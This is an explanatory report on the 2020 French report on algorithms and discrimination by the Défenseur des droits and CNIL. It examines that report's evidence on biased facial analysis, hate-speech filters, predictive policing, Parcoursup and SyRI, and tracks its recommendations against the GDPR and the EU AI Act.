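# The 2020 report on algorithms and discrimination by France's Défenseur des droits and CNIL

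## What is the 2020 report, and who produced it?

*Algorithmes : prévenir l'automatisation des discriminations* ("Algorithms: preventing automated discrimination") is a short report published at the end of May 2020. The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman and equality body, produced it in partnership with the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority. It covers software that sorts, scores or selects people, for example for a job, a university place or a benefit inspection, and in doing so treats some groups worse than others, often without anyone intending it.

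The French original, the Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes* (2020), is a twelve-page brochure with eight pages of text and 35 footnotes. Roughly half of the text explains how discrimination gets into an algorithm and why its victims seldom notice. The rest makes non-binding recommendations for training, research, wider duties of transparency, and impact assessments, which are studies, done before a system is used, of the harm it could do to people's rights. The Défenseur's staff did not test any systems for the report. They drew on academic studies, press articles, a Dutch court ruling and the institution's own earlier decisions, and they acknowledged that the available research still largely concerned American systems.

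### Two institutions with different powers

"Défenseur des droits" is the name of both an institution and the person who heads it. Article 71-1 of the Constitution provides for the office. In May 2020 its holder was Jacques Toubon, a former justice minister with less than two months left in his six-year term. The office handles disputes between citizens and public services. It is also France's equality body, which EU law requires each member state to have to help victims of discrimination.

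Complaints to the Défenseur des droits are free. Anyone who believes their rights have been violated can write in, fill out a web form or visit one of 510 local delegates, according to the press kit for the institution's *Rapport annuel d'activité* (2020). Toubon's successor told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the institution received nearly 5,200 discrimination complaints in 2020, most often about employment. Its staff can demand documents, mediate, issue recommendations and submit observations to a court hearing a case, but they cannot fine anyone or overturn a decision. The institution's influence therefore depends heavily on publicity and access to lawmakers. Toubon had that access. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale (2020) on 1 July, his hosts thanked him for his availability and noted how often members working on bills had consulted him.

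The CNIL is older than the Défenseur des droits and has a narrower remit, but it can impose fines. It enforces the French data protection law of 6 January 1978 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its director of compliance, Thomas Dautieu, told members of parliament in November 2020 that it received more than 14,000 complaints a year, many of them about the workplace (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 47*, 2020). It can inspect an organisation's systems, and its fines under the GDPR can reach 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers cover the use of personal data. In a contribution to an annual survey of racism in France, the CNIL (2022) stated that its enforcement work does not specifically concern racism and discrimination. Its staff may come across discrimination while investigating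 a complaint about something else, and if they find an offence they can report it to the public prosecutor.

### The terms, and the gap between two bodies of law

In 2017, the CNIL defined an algorithm as a finite and unambiguous series of steps that leads from inputs to a result. Training slides from the ERA, an academy of European law, quote the CNIL's example of a cooking recipe. A person writes the steps of a traditional algorithm, whereas a learning algorithm derives its rules from example data. A spam filter, for instance, learns to recognize junk mail from thousands of messages that users have already thrown out. Its programmers choose the examples and the goal, but they do not write the resulting rule and may find it hard to say exactly what it is.

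Equality law forbids treating people unequally because of certain traits, called protected characteristics. Age is one, so an employer may not turn down a bookkeeper for being 55. The French criminal code has a long list of these traits, including sex, origin, disability, surname, pregnancy and place of residence (reproduced in Besse, Castets Renard and Loubes, 2020, *Impacts & Risques des Algorithmes d'IA*).

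Discrimination is direct when someone treats people worse because of a protected characteristic, as a landlord does who rejects applicants because they are of foreign origin. It is indirect when a rule looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For example, a minimum height for security guards applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are necessary and appropriate. The law of 27 May 2008, on which the Défenseur relies, covers unequal treatment whether or not the person responsible intended it or was aware of it, as members of the Assemblée nationale heard during their inquiry into racism.

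A proxy is a neutral-looking piece of data that is correlated with a protected characteristic. From a first name alone, a shop can guess a customer's sex and often her approximate age. The CNIL gives a more troubling case from recruitment software, in which a candidate's address can stand in for a real or supposed ethnic origin. (In France the address is an awkward example, since place of residence is itself on the protected list.)

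In data protection law, sensitive data means personal data about matters such as health, religion, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The law forbids using it except in listed cases. One of these is consent, which is why a dating site can ask its members about their religion. The list of sensitive data only partly overlaps with the list of characteristics protected by equality law. Sex and age, for instance, are protected characteristics but not sensitive data.

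Neither data protection law nor equality law deals easily with a discriminatory algorithm. Suppose a firm trains a program on its past hires, and the program learns to favour graduates of certain schools. The training file contains no sensitive data, so the strictest prohibition in data protection law does not apply. Equality law does apply if the preference disadvantages applicants of immigrant origin without good reason. But an equality body depends heavily on complaints, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. To find a pattern, someone would have to compare outcomes across groups. They would need to know the applicants' origin, which is the kind of information that data protection law restricts most tightly.

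French constitutional law makes discrimination harder to measure. In a decision of 15 November 2007, the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, held that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. Researchers can still use names, nationality, or questions about how people see their own background, but an ordinary employer who wants to audit a recruitment tool has fewer options.

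The GDPR links data protection to discrimination in recital 71, which Besse and colleagues quote at length. Under this recital, organisations that profile people should prevent discriminatory effects based on origin, health, opinions and similar grounds. But a recital guides how a regulation is interpreted and creates no duty of its own.

The two institutions can complement each other. In March 2020, for example, the president of the estate agents' federation, FNAIM, announced a shared file of tenants who had missed rent payments. The Défenseur des droits saw a risk for people in financial difficulty and asked the CNIL whether such a file would be legal. The CNIL met the federation and told it that the file could include only unjustified arrears, and no tenant who was in the middle of settling a dispute. FNAIM dropped the project. The case involved no algorithm, but the 2020 partnership relied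 on the same division of labour, in which one body raises the question of discrimination and the other applies rules backed by sanctions.

### From the 2012 guide to the seminar

The two bodies had already worked together. Under the 1978 law, the Défenseur des droits has a non-voting, consultative seat in the CNIL's college, the group of commissioners that takes its decisions. In 2012 the two bodies published a guide for employers and others in the labour market, *Mesurer pour progresser vers l'égalité des chances* ("Measuring to make progress towards equal opportunities"). The guide is much longer than the 2020 report, with 24 practical sheets over 110 pages, and addresses how to measure discrimination lawfully in a country that restricts ethnic statistics. One method it describes uses surnames. The two bodies signed a formal partnership agreement in 2015.

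Each institution had also worked on algorithms separately. The Défenseur published a guide in 2015 on recruiting with digital tools without discriminating, and a report in September 2017 on the fight against benefit fraud and its effects on users' rights. It issued decisions in December 2018 and January 2019 on Parcoursup, the national platform for university applications. At a seminar on algorithms in insurance, Slimane Laoufi of the Défenseur des droits called the fight against discrimination the central issue, according to the minutes in *Compte rendu Algorithmes et risques de discriminations* (2017), from the French human rights league (LDH).

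The CNIL came to the subject through the 2016 Digital Republic Act, which gave it the task of leading public reflection on the ethics of new technology. The main result was a December 2017 report on the ethical issues raised by algorithms and artificial intelligence, *Comment permettre à l'Homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"). A few months earlier, the CNIL had given the higher education ministry formal notice over APB, the admissions system that preceded Parcoursup.

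On 28 and 29 May 2020 the two bodies held a seminar on algorithms, bias and discrimination. By the CNIL's account, the Défenseur organised it and the CNIL helped to prepare and run it. The Défenseur des droits' press release, *Algorithmes et discriminations* (2020), describes the participants as specialists, researchers, lawyers and developers, and reports that all the experts pointed to considerable risks of discrimination. It names none of them, so readers cannot tell whether sceptics, software vendors or people with experience of discrimination took part. The experts' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the risks are considerable.

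The report dates from the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic. It opens by noting that the use of digital tools had grown as never before, and that people did not always know these tools relied on algorithms. However, none of its main examples concerns the pandemic. Its argument belongs to a longer French discussion, usually traced to the Villani report of March 2018, a proposal for a national strategy on artificial intelligence that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote for the government. The Villani report had already proposed a "Discrimination Impact Assessment", a direct precursor of one of the 2020 recommendations.

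The Défenseur des droits complained that the subject had "long been a blind spot in public debate". This is hard to defend as a description of expert discussion, because the report's own footnotes cite a study of bias and fairness from the engineering school Télécom Paris (February 2019), a book on women and artificial intelligence (2019), a report on public algorithms by students of the national school of administration (June 2019), and *Algorithms* (2020), a report on algorithmic bias that the think tank Institut Montaigne had published only two months earlier. The complaint is fairer if it concerns the wider public, or the organisations that buy and run such systems. Later, the Défenseur writes more carefully that awareness in France "is slow to emerge" despite the Villani report and a few other initiatives.

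### Dates, authorship and two versions

The report is dated only May 2020. The press release announcing it went out on Sunday 31 May, two days after the seminar closed, and the CNIL then published the report on 2 June, according to a law firm's note, Inside Global Tech's *French CNIL publishes paper on algorithmic discrimination* (2020). This timetable seems at odds with the CNIL's statement that the recommendations were a product of the seminar. A weekend is very little time to draft and footnote a report, so the Défenseur's staff probably had most of it ready beforehand. The report was likely retouched afterwards too, since a December 2021 copy of the press release links to a French file with 5 June 2020 in its name.

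Accounts differ on who wrote the report. The law firm's note credits it to the CNIL in the headline and to the Défenseur des droits in the first sentence. In November 2020 Caroline Abadie, the member of parliament who was rapporteur of the inquiry into racism, called it "co-written" by the two institutions. Her word is weak evidence, because she also described the report as dealing with online hate, which appears in it only as one example, and with the way algorithms confine people to what they already like, which does not appear in it.

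Judging by its text, the 2020 report is best described as a report by the Défenseur des droits to which the CNIL contributed on data protection and lent its name. The Défenseur alone holds the copyright. In the text, the Défenseur "wishes to raise awareness, in partnership with the CNIL", and promises to continue the work with the CNIL as the first of several partners. In its own account, the CNIL claims a share in the recommendations only where they concern the protection of personal data. Its thinking also appears elsewhere in the report, where the advice that professionals should learn to "garder la main" over algorithms repeats the title of the CNIL's 2017 report.

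The report also has an English version, *Algorithms* (2020), published under the institution's English name, Defender of Rights. It follows the French closely but loses some meaning. For example, the first recommendation is headed "Former et sensibiliser" ("train and raise awareness") in French, but the English heading mistranslates "Former" as "Inform".

The English version omits a one-sentence warning that follows an example about software that wrongly flags messages by Black Americans as hate speech. According to the French text, nobody can ignore such risks now that platforms in France have only 24 hours to take down hateful content that users report, and will therefore rely fully on algorithms. The footnote refers to a bill that parliament adopted on 13 May 2020, known as the Avia law after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. But the law was not yet in force, and on 18 June the Constitutional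 Council struck down the 24-hour duty as a disproportionate restriction on freedom of expression. That ruling would explain the omission if the translation was done after 18 June, but both brochures are dated only May 2020.

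## How does the report say algorithms discriminate, and does its evidence hold?

The Défenseur des droits argues that bias can enter an algorithm at any stage, from its original purpose to the maintenance of its code, because people design algorithms and the data reflect what people have done. It therefore rejects the idea that applying the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone makes an algorithm treat people more equally than a prejudiced official would.

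The simplest way for an algorithm to discriminate is by design. A landlord's software could, for instance, deduct points for a foreign surname. The Défenseur accepts that some protected characteristics can be lawful criteria if their use is proportionate to a legitimate aim, as when an insurer considers health or a bank considers age, but it considers sex and origin never lawful. French labour law is a little more flexible about sex and allows a director, for example, to insist on a woman for a woman's part. The report contains no real case of deliberate bias, and the Défenseur thinks discriminatory effects more often come from mechanisms that are harder to spot.

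### Unrepresentative data

A learning algorithm that has seen few examples of a group tends to make more mistakes about that group. The Défenseur's main example is facial recognition. A footnote citing a 2018 study gives error rates for Amazon's Rekognition software ranging from 1% for men with lighter skin to 35% for women with darker skin.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, but not Amazon. They ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries through each product and counted how often it got the person's sex wrong. This is a different task from identifying the person.

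| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ | Footnote in the 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 35% |

The footnote's figures are the worst result for each group, rounded, whichever company it came from. The MIT News article it cites gives results for three programs, so the mistake probably arose in drafting the report. The Défenseur could have made a similar point about Amazon by citing *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which tested Amazon's Rekognition and found that it performed badly on darker-skinned women.

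The report is also too confident about the cause of the errors. According to the Défenseur, the 2018 study attributed them to the predominance of white male faces in the data behind the systems. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might under-represent some kinds of face, but they could not check because the companies had not disclosed it. They did show that lighter-skinned faces made up 80% and 86% of two public collections that researchers use for testing. They also repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, where image quality was consistent, and the gap in error rates remained. Their study is strong evidence that error rates were unequal, but much weaker evidence of why.

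The Défenseur adds a second example, a voice-recognition system that worked less well when a woman took the controls of a helicopter. The example is based on a single anecdote in *Le Monde*.

### Data that record past discrimination

Data that cover everyone can still mislead if they record the results of unequal treatment. Women hold fewer senior posts than men and earn less. The Défenseur argues that an algorithm trained on employment records might therefore rate women as less productive and recommend fewer of them. It cites a 2016 meeting of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in a footnote, but names no employer or product that did this.

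The evidence on hate-speech filters is better, though the Défenseur overstates it. According to the report, American studies had shown that the main automatic systems were 1.5 times more likely to flag messages by African Americans as offensive or hateful. The number comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained their own classifiers on two public collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled, then ran them on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. One classifier classed 20.0% of the tweets by African American authors as "offensive", against 13.5% of those by white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. When the researchers compared tweets by dialect instead of by the author's race, the ratio was more than two to one.

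So the figure does not describe the main systems in use. The Défenseur took it from a passage on the news site Vox, which wrote of "leading AI models". Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech may actually end up amplifying racial bias* reproduces the passage. Sap and colleagues found a similar bias in Perspective, a publicly available tool from Google's parent company, but they did not measure which messages any platform removed.

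The ratio also depends on the researchers' stated assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. Another of their results does not depend on it. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, one classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users.

The Défenseur blames the people who labelled the data, and an experiment by Sap and colleagues supports this. They asked new workers to rate, from 0 to 1, whether tweets could offend anyone. The average score for tweets in African American English was 0.55, but fell to 0.44 when the instructions drew attention to the dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same kind of bias with all five datasets they examined.

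### Neutral criteria that become a proxy

The Défenseur says discriminatory effects most often come from combinations of neutral criteria. A learning algorithm finds patterns in data that predict a given result. If several harmless-looking pieces of data together correlate with a protected characteristic, the algorithm can treat the protected group differently without any record of who belongs to it.

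A single criterion can be enough to discriminate. In an invented example, a university receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. It admits 40% of applicants from a list of schools it trusts and 10% of all others. Half of group A went to a listed school, but only a fifth of group B did, so the university admits 250 applicants from group A and 160 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
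|---|---|---|
| Listed schools | 500 apply, 200 get in | 200 apply, 80 get in |
| Other schools | 500 apply, 50 get in | 800 apply, 80 get in |
| Total | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

No rule mentions the group, and two applicants from the same kind of school have the same chance regardless of group. The whole gap between the groups comes from which schools their members attended. Whether this is indirect discrimination in law depends on the university's justification for the list. It has an argument if students from listed schools do much better on the course and grades alone cannot predict this, but not if it drew up the list out of habit.

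The closest real case in the report is Parcoursup, the national platform where some 812,000 people opened applications in 2018. Committees at each university assess the applicants and may use software to rank them provisionally. In decision 2019-021, the Défenseur des droits (2019) dealt with complaints from a senator, the head of the Seine-Saint-Denis departmental council, and a group of unions and associations. The complainants feared that committees were marking applicants up or down according to their *lycée*, or upper secondary school.

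The investigation found one clear instance, in which committees at a Paris university had used a fixed setting that favoured every Paris lycée because they had misunderstood the rules on taking students from outside the area. The minister also reported that one Paris university used the school of origin in its own software, to avoid penalising applicants from certain lycées known for severe marking. The Défenseur found no university that sorted applications entirely by machine, but this is weak evidence that none did, since most of the universities did not supply the information it had requested.

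In the 2020 report, the Défenseur cites this decision to show that using an applicant's school of origin could disadvantage young people of immigrant origin, given how segregated housing and schools are in the Paris region. The decision itself is based on place of residence and does not mention immigrant origin. The state assigns most pupils to a lycée by address, so a university that excludes applicants because of where their school is may be discriminating by where they live. The step from residence to origin is plausible, and the arithmetic above shows how it would work. But the Défenseur had no admission rates by origin to confirm it, and such figures are hard to obtain in France. People also chose the Paris setting, so the case is not evidence that a learning algorithm found a proxy on its own.

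After the Défenseur's decision, France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2021), still questioned the effects of letting universities see an applicant's lycée. A later bill in the Assemblée nationale was meant to stop universities from using this information, and its sponsor cited the decision.

As an example of proxies that a program finds by itself, the report cites Target, an American retailer that built a model to identify pregnant customers from their purchases of 25 products. The case shows that a company can infer pregnancy, a protected characteristic in France, from what a customer buys. It does not show that Target treated anyone worse, as the company wanted the model for advertising. An employer could use such a model to reject women who would soon need maternity leave, but the Défenseur says only that such models "could" have discriminatory uses or effects.

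### Feedback loops

The Défenseur next claims that bias tends to grow once a system is in use, and gives the example of PredPol, an American program that forecasts where crime will happen. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol marks squares 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side on a map for each police shift, and the company advises officers to spend their free time on the shift there.

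The loop begins with police records, which show more crime in minority districts because police have long stopped and arrested people there more than elsewhere. The program learns from those records and sends patrols back to the same districts, where officers record offences that would have gone unseen without a patrol. Those new records lead the program to forecast even more crime there.

This can happen even if two districts have the same amount of crime. Suppose police happen to have recorded slightly more in one. If every patrol goes to that district, officers find new crimes only there, and the gap in recorded crime widens. Ensign, Friedler and Neville (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017) used a mathematical model to prove why police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. The Défenseur does not cite this proof, and the footnote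 refers instead to a 2016 draft about hiring, which Sorelle Friedler also co-wrote.

The strength of the feedback loop depends a lot on who reports the crimes. When victims call the police, their reports add crimes to the record even where no officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. PredPol's co-founder, Jeff Brantingham, told MeriTalk SLG that the program used reported crimes, not arrest records or drug offences, though he conceded that "all data has some bias". But the data also included incidents that officers had reported themselves, according to The Markup, and four municipalities used PredPol to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice.

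The report wrongly lists population density, nearby bars and transport among PredPol's inputs. The company's own list had only the type, place and time of each incident and a case number (PredPol, 2019). For a trial with the New York police, it required the type, place and time, according to documents compiled by the Brennan Center (2021), a legal policy institute. Other crime-prediction products do use map features such as bars, so the Défenseur's staff may have confused them with PredPol. The mistake barely weakens the argument, because location alone can act as a proxy for race or income.

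The best evidence on PredPol came after the report. The Markup and the news site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there. In Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away.

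That establishes unequal targeting, but a feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions and record more crime as a result. In 11 jurisdictions, The Markup found that arrest rates in the marked areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime for that time. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), police in Plainfield, New Jersey, told reporters that they rarely, if ever, used PredPol to direct patrols, so there was probably little or no feedback loop, at least in Plainfield.

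Predictive policing software is not always biased against the same group. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a study of Baltimore, found that bias grew in most of its scenarios. But a shift in the pattern of reported crime could change which group received the most police attention, and in some cases the software led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods.

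The Défenseur goes too far in extending the point from PredPol to "smart" systems in general. Bias grows in this way only if a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from, and many learning algorithms do not change after release until engineers retrain them. Retraining can also reduce bias. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ products, all three had improved considerably.

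### Systematic and hard to see

The Défenseur concludes that automation could make discrimination more systematic while giving it "an appearance of objectivity", a phrase from the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner. A recruiter's prejudice varies from day to day and colleagues may not share it, but a biased algorithm applies its bias to every case. The report cites no study that compares human with automated decisions. The argument is still reasonable, particularly if many employers buy the same software, because a candidate whom one firm rejects unfairly then gains little by applying to another that uses it.

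The same consistency makes software easier to test. Researchers can run 1,270 photographs through a product and count the mistakes, which nobody can do with a recruiter. The Institut Montaigne had said in March 2020 that algorithms can both increase and reduce discrimination, but the Défenseur says little about their potential to reduce it.

Victims seldom notice the discrimination because it shows only at group level. In the invented example, a rejected applicant from group B who asked around at school would find that classmates from group A had fared no better. Only someone with the totals could see the gap between 25% and 16%. Algorithmic discrimination differs only in degree here, since human discrimination is often hidden too, as when a landlord never calls back.

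The Défenseur adds that such systems tend to monitor people who are already disadvantaged, citing SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked files from several public bodies and gave people points for each risk indicator they matched, with more points for rarer indicators. If the total passed a threshold, officials checked the case and could file a risk report. According to the Défenseur, the government admitted in court that SyRI targeted districts with many benefit recipients, without evidence of more fraud there.

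The Hague District Court (2020) ruled the SyRI legislation unlawful on 5 February 2020 because it gave too little protection to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, not on grounds of discrimination. The risk model was secret, and the people concerned did not know that a risk report about them existed. The judges held that using SyRI only in "problem districts" was not necessarily disproportionate, but they saw a risk that it would make links based on bias, for instance about low social status or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, they could not assess whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

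The Défenseur's footnote gives the court's grounds correctly, while the main text mentions only the lawsuit and the government's admission. The ruling does not prove that SyRI was biased, but it supports the Défenseur's argument about the invisibility of algorithmic discrimination. Even with the state as a party to the case, the court could not determine whether the system was biased.

Parcoursup and SyRI are the only European systems that the Défenseur discusses in detail. The available studies were mostly American, and the Défenseur acknowledges in the English version that Europe uses algorithms less, regulates them more and has a different population. Some of the American results probably apply in Europe too. A face-analysis product that misjudges darker-skinned women in Boston will do the same in Marseille. But a filter for French messages would need its own tests, and a study of American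 patrols is weak evidence about French ones. The American researchers also had information that their French counterparts often lack. The Markup's reporters could compare predictions with the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, and Sap and colleagues had messages from people who had stated their race.

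## What did it recommend, and how much of that is now law?

The Défenseur des droits recommended training professionals, supporting research, extending information and transparency duties, and requiring impact assessments. Most of what has since become law did so through the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act's most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services. Some of these duties apply to the provider, which develops a system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

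As of the end of 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in those fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms need. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates.

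The AI Act also covers fewer systems than the 2020 report. It applies to software that infers how to produce its output, which generally excludes formulas whose weights a person has set. The Défenseur was worried about both kinds of system. The Parcoursup setting that favoured Paris lycées was probably a simple formula, so the AI Act might not have covered it even if the Act had fully applied.

### Training

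French law already required some training in 2020. Under the labour code, recruiters in all recruitment agencies and in firms with at least 300 employees must take a course on non-discrimination in hiring at least every five years. This requirement does not cover the engineers who write the recruiters' software.

The Défenseur thought that data specialists in Europe knew little about discrimination law, and that the people who bought and used their systems needed to learn to remain critical of them. It also repeated a common criticism that the computing professions lack diversity, but made no proposals about hiring. Two months earlier, the Institut Montaigne had made diverse design teams one of its four main recommendations.

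Article 4 of the AI Act has required training since February 2025 for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support it, and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The stated reason for the change was the burden on smaller firms. The EU's data protection bodies had advised in January that companies should still have to ensure literacy, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. Formal enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

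Article 4 requires firms to consider the people on whom they will use a system, but it does not mention discrimination. A company that teaches its recruiters to write better prompts may well comply. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, which is closer to what the Défenseur wanted.

### Research, and the ban on ethnic data

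The Défenseur wanted more European and French studies that measure bias. It suggested that these studies should combine computing, economics and law, and that public research bodies and public procurement could support them. The recommendation was not binding, and no law has made it so. The AI Act does exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

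The recommendation does not mention the main legal obstacle, which is that Article 9 of the GDPR and the French law of 1978 ban processing data about ethnic origin. The exceptions include explicit consent, and statistics and scientific research under safeguards. University researchers can use these more easily than employers can, because a job applicant who fears rejection can hardly consent freely. A 2007 decision by the Constitutional Council further limits studies of diversity. These rules do not prevent an employer from comparing results for men and women, because sex is not sensitive data.

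Researchers can use surnames instead, as the two institutions explained in their 2012 guide, but this puts some people in the wrong group, which makes discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose an employer interviews 30% of applicants without an immigrant background and 20% of those with one. A researcher sorts the applicants into two lists by surname, but 20% of the people on the "immigrant background" list have no immigrant background, and 5% of those on the other list do. The interview rates on the two lists are then 22% and 29.5%, so the researcher finds a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

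The Institut Montaigne proposed a more direct solution, which it called active fairness. Testers would include protected characteristics in the data and check whether the results depend on them. They would do so only to test for bias, on a sample of users, and after declaring an impact assessment to the CNIL.

The EU has now adopted a similar rule. Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since July 2026, allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, pseudonymise it (replace names with codes, for instance), and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

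This removes only part of the obstacle, because most firms hold no data on their applicants' origin that they could use. Article 4a also forbids other parties from accessing the data, which on a plain reading would exclude outside auditors and academics. The article does not require deployers to look for bias, or anyone to look for it in systems that are not high-risk. It is unclear how the article fits with the 2007 decision.

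The Défenseur's other research topic was "fair learning", which means designing algorithms for equality and explainability as well as performance. This requires a choice between kinds of fairness. In the previous section's invented university, the preference for listed schools gave group A 250 places and group B 160. To give each group 205 places, the university could ignore applicants' schools and admit 20.5% from each. If it wants to equalise the places and still favour listed schools, it has to treat applicants from the same school differently because of their group.

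Ignoring the school lowers the standard of the intake if students from listed schools do better on the course, while treating applicants differently because of their group is direct discrimination if the groups are defined by origin. The Institut Montaigne went further and called full fairness between individuals and full fairness between groups mathematically incompatible. The two conflict here only because the groups attended listed schools at different rates, but such differences are common in practice. The Défenseur presents fair learning as a research challenge and does not discuss who should choose between the two options.

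### Information and explanation

In 2020, people's right to an explanation of a decision depended on who made it and how automated it was. Article 13 of the GDPR requires public and private organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". But this duty clearly applies only when no human plays a real part in the decision.

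French administrative law is broader for public bodies because it also covers decisions that an official makes with an algorithm's help. On request, the administration must tell the person how, and how much, the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and what parameters and weights it applied to their case. For instance, a parent whose child did not get a nursery place could learn that a committee had confirmed a computer's ranking and that income counted for 30 points out of 100, but not how families of immigrant origin had fared overall. These duties come from the Digital Republic Act, which Parliament passed in 2016, although the Defender of Rights' English version of the report dates it to 2018.

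The Défenseur wanted similar duties for private firms. It also wanted these duties to cover algorithms that make no decisions about individuals or use no personal data, which can include crime-prediction software.

The report's most useful proposal was to let third parties see an algorithm's criteria, since individual applicants seldom notice bias. To support this, the Défenseur cited the Constitutional Council's decision of 3 April 2020 on Parcoursup, the national university admissions platform. The law let rejected applicants ask how a university had assessed them but didn't give outsiders that right, and in June 2019 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had rejected an association's request to see the algorithmic procedures.

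The Constitutional Council upheld the restriction on transparency towards third parties because secrecy protects the independence of teaching staff and the authority of their decisions. But it added a condition, based on the right in the 1789 Declaration to hold public officials to account. Once admissions are over, each institution must publish its criteria and disclose how far it used algorithms. The Défenseur's statement that the Council "noted" that this transparency was insufficient is therefore only half right. The required disclosures help outsiders spot a suspicious criterion, such as the school of origin, but do not include admission rates by group.

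The AI Act will extend the right to an explanation to private firms. Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a significant decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers by Agent Liability EU, notes that the right applies even if a human made the final decision. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then. Outsiders get much less information, mainly a public database with a short description of most high-risk systems.

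Public bodies have also been slow to meet their existing duties. Most universities did not give the Défenseur the information it requested about Parcoursup, and in 2024 it was still urging administrations to comply with the transparency rules.

### Human review

Some rules on automated decisions stop applying once a human takes part, so an organisation can avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Défenseur wanted human intervention to be more than symbolic and asked for a review of rules that depend on the level of automation.

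In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. It found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings, without any human involvement. The human rights league, LDH, had complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the CNIL cooperated with it, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

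The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022 and Uber has since stopped the practice, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension, according to Euronext's *Exclusive Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

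If the fine stands, it will show that regulators can punish the absence of review, but it gives little guidance on how much review is enough. The EU's Court of Justice came closer to answering that in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides. Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand, question and override the output, but a reviewer with two minutes per file may still approve almost everything. The obvious check is to measure how often reviewers overrule the software, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires deployers to publish that figure.

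### Impact assessments, monitoring and the audit question

In 2020, Article 35 of the GDPR already required an impact assessment for any use of personal data likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The organisation must describe what it plans to do, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. The Défenseur accepted that this assessment could already cover discrimination. But the article does not mention discrimination, so an employer could write at length about the security of its CV database and say very little about who gets an interview.

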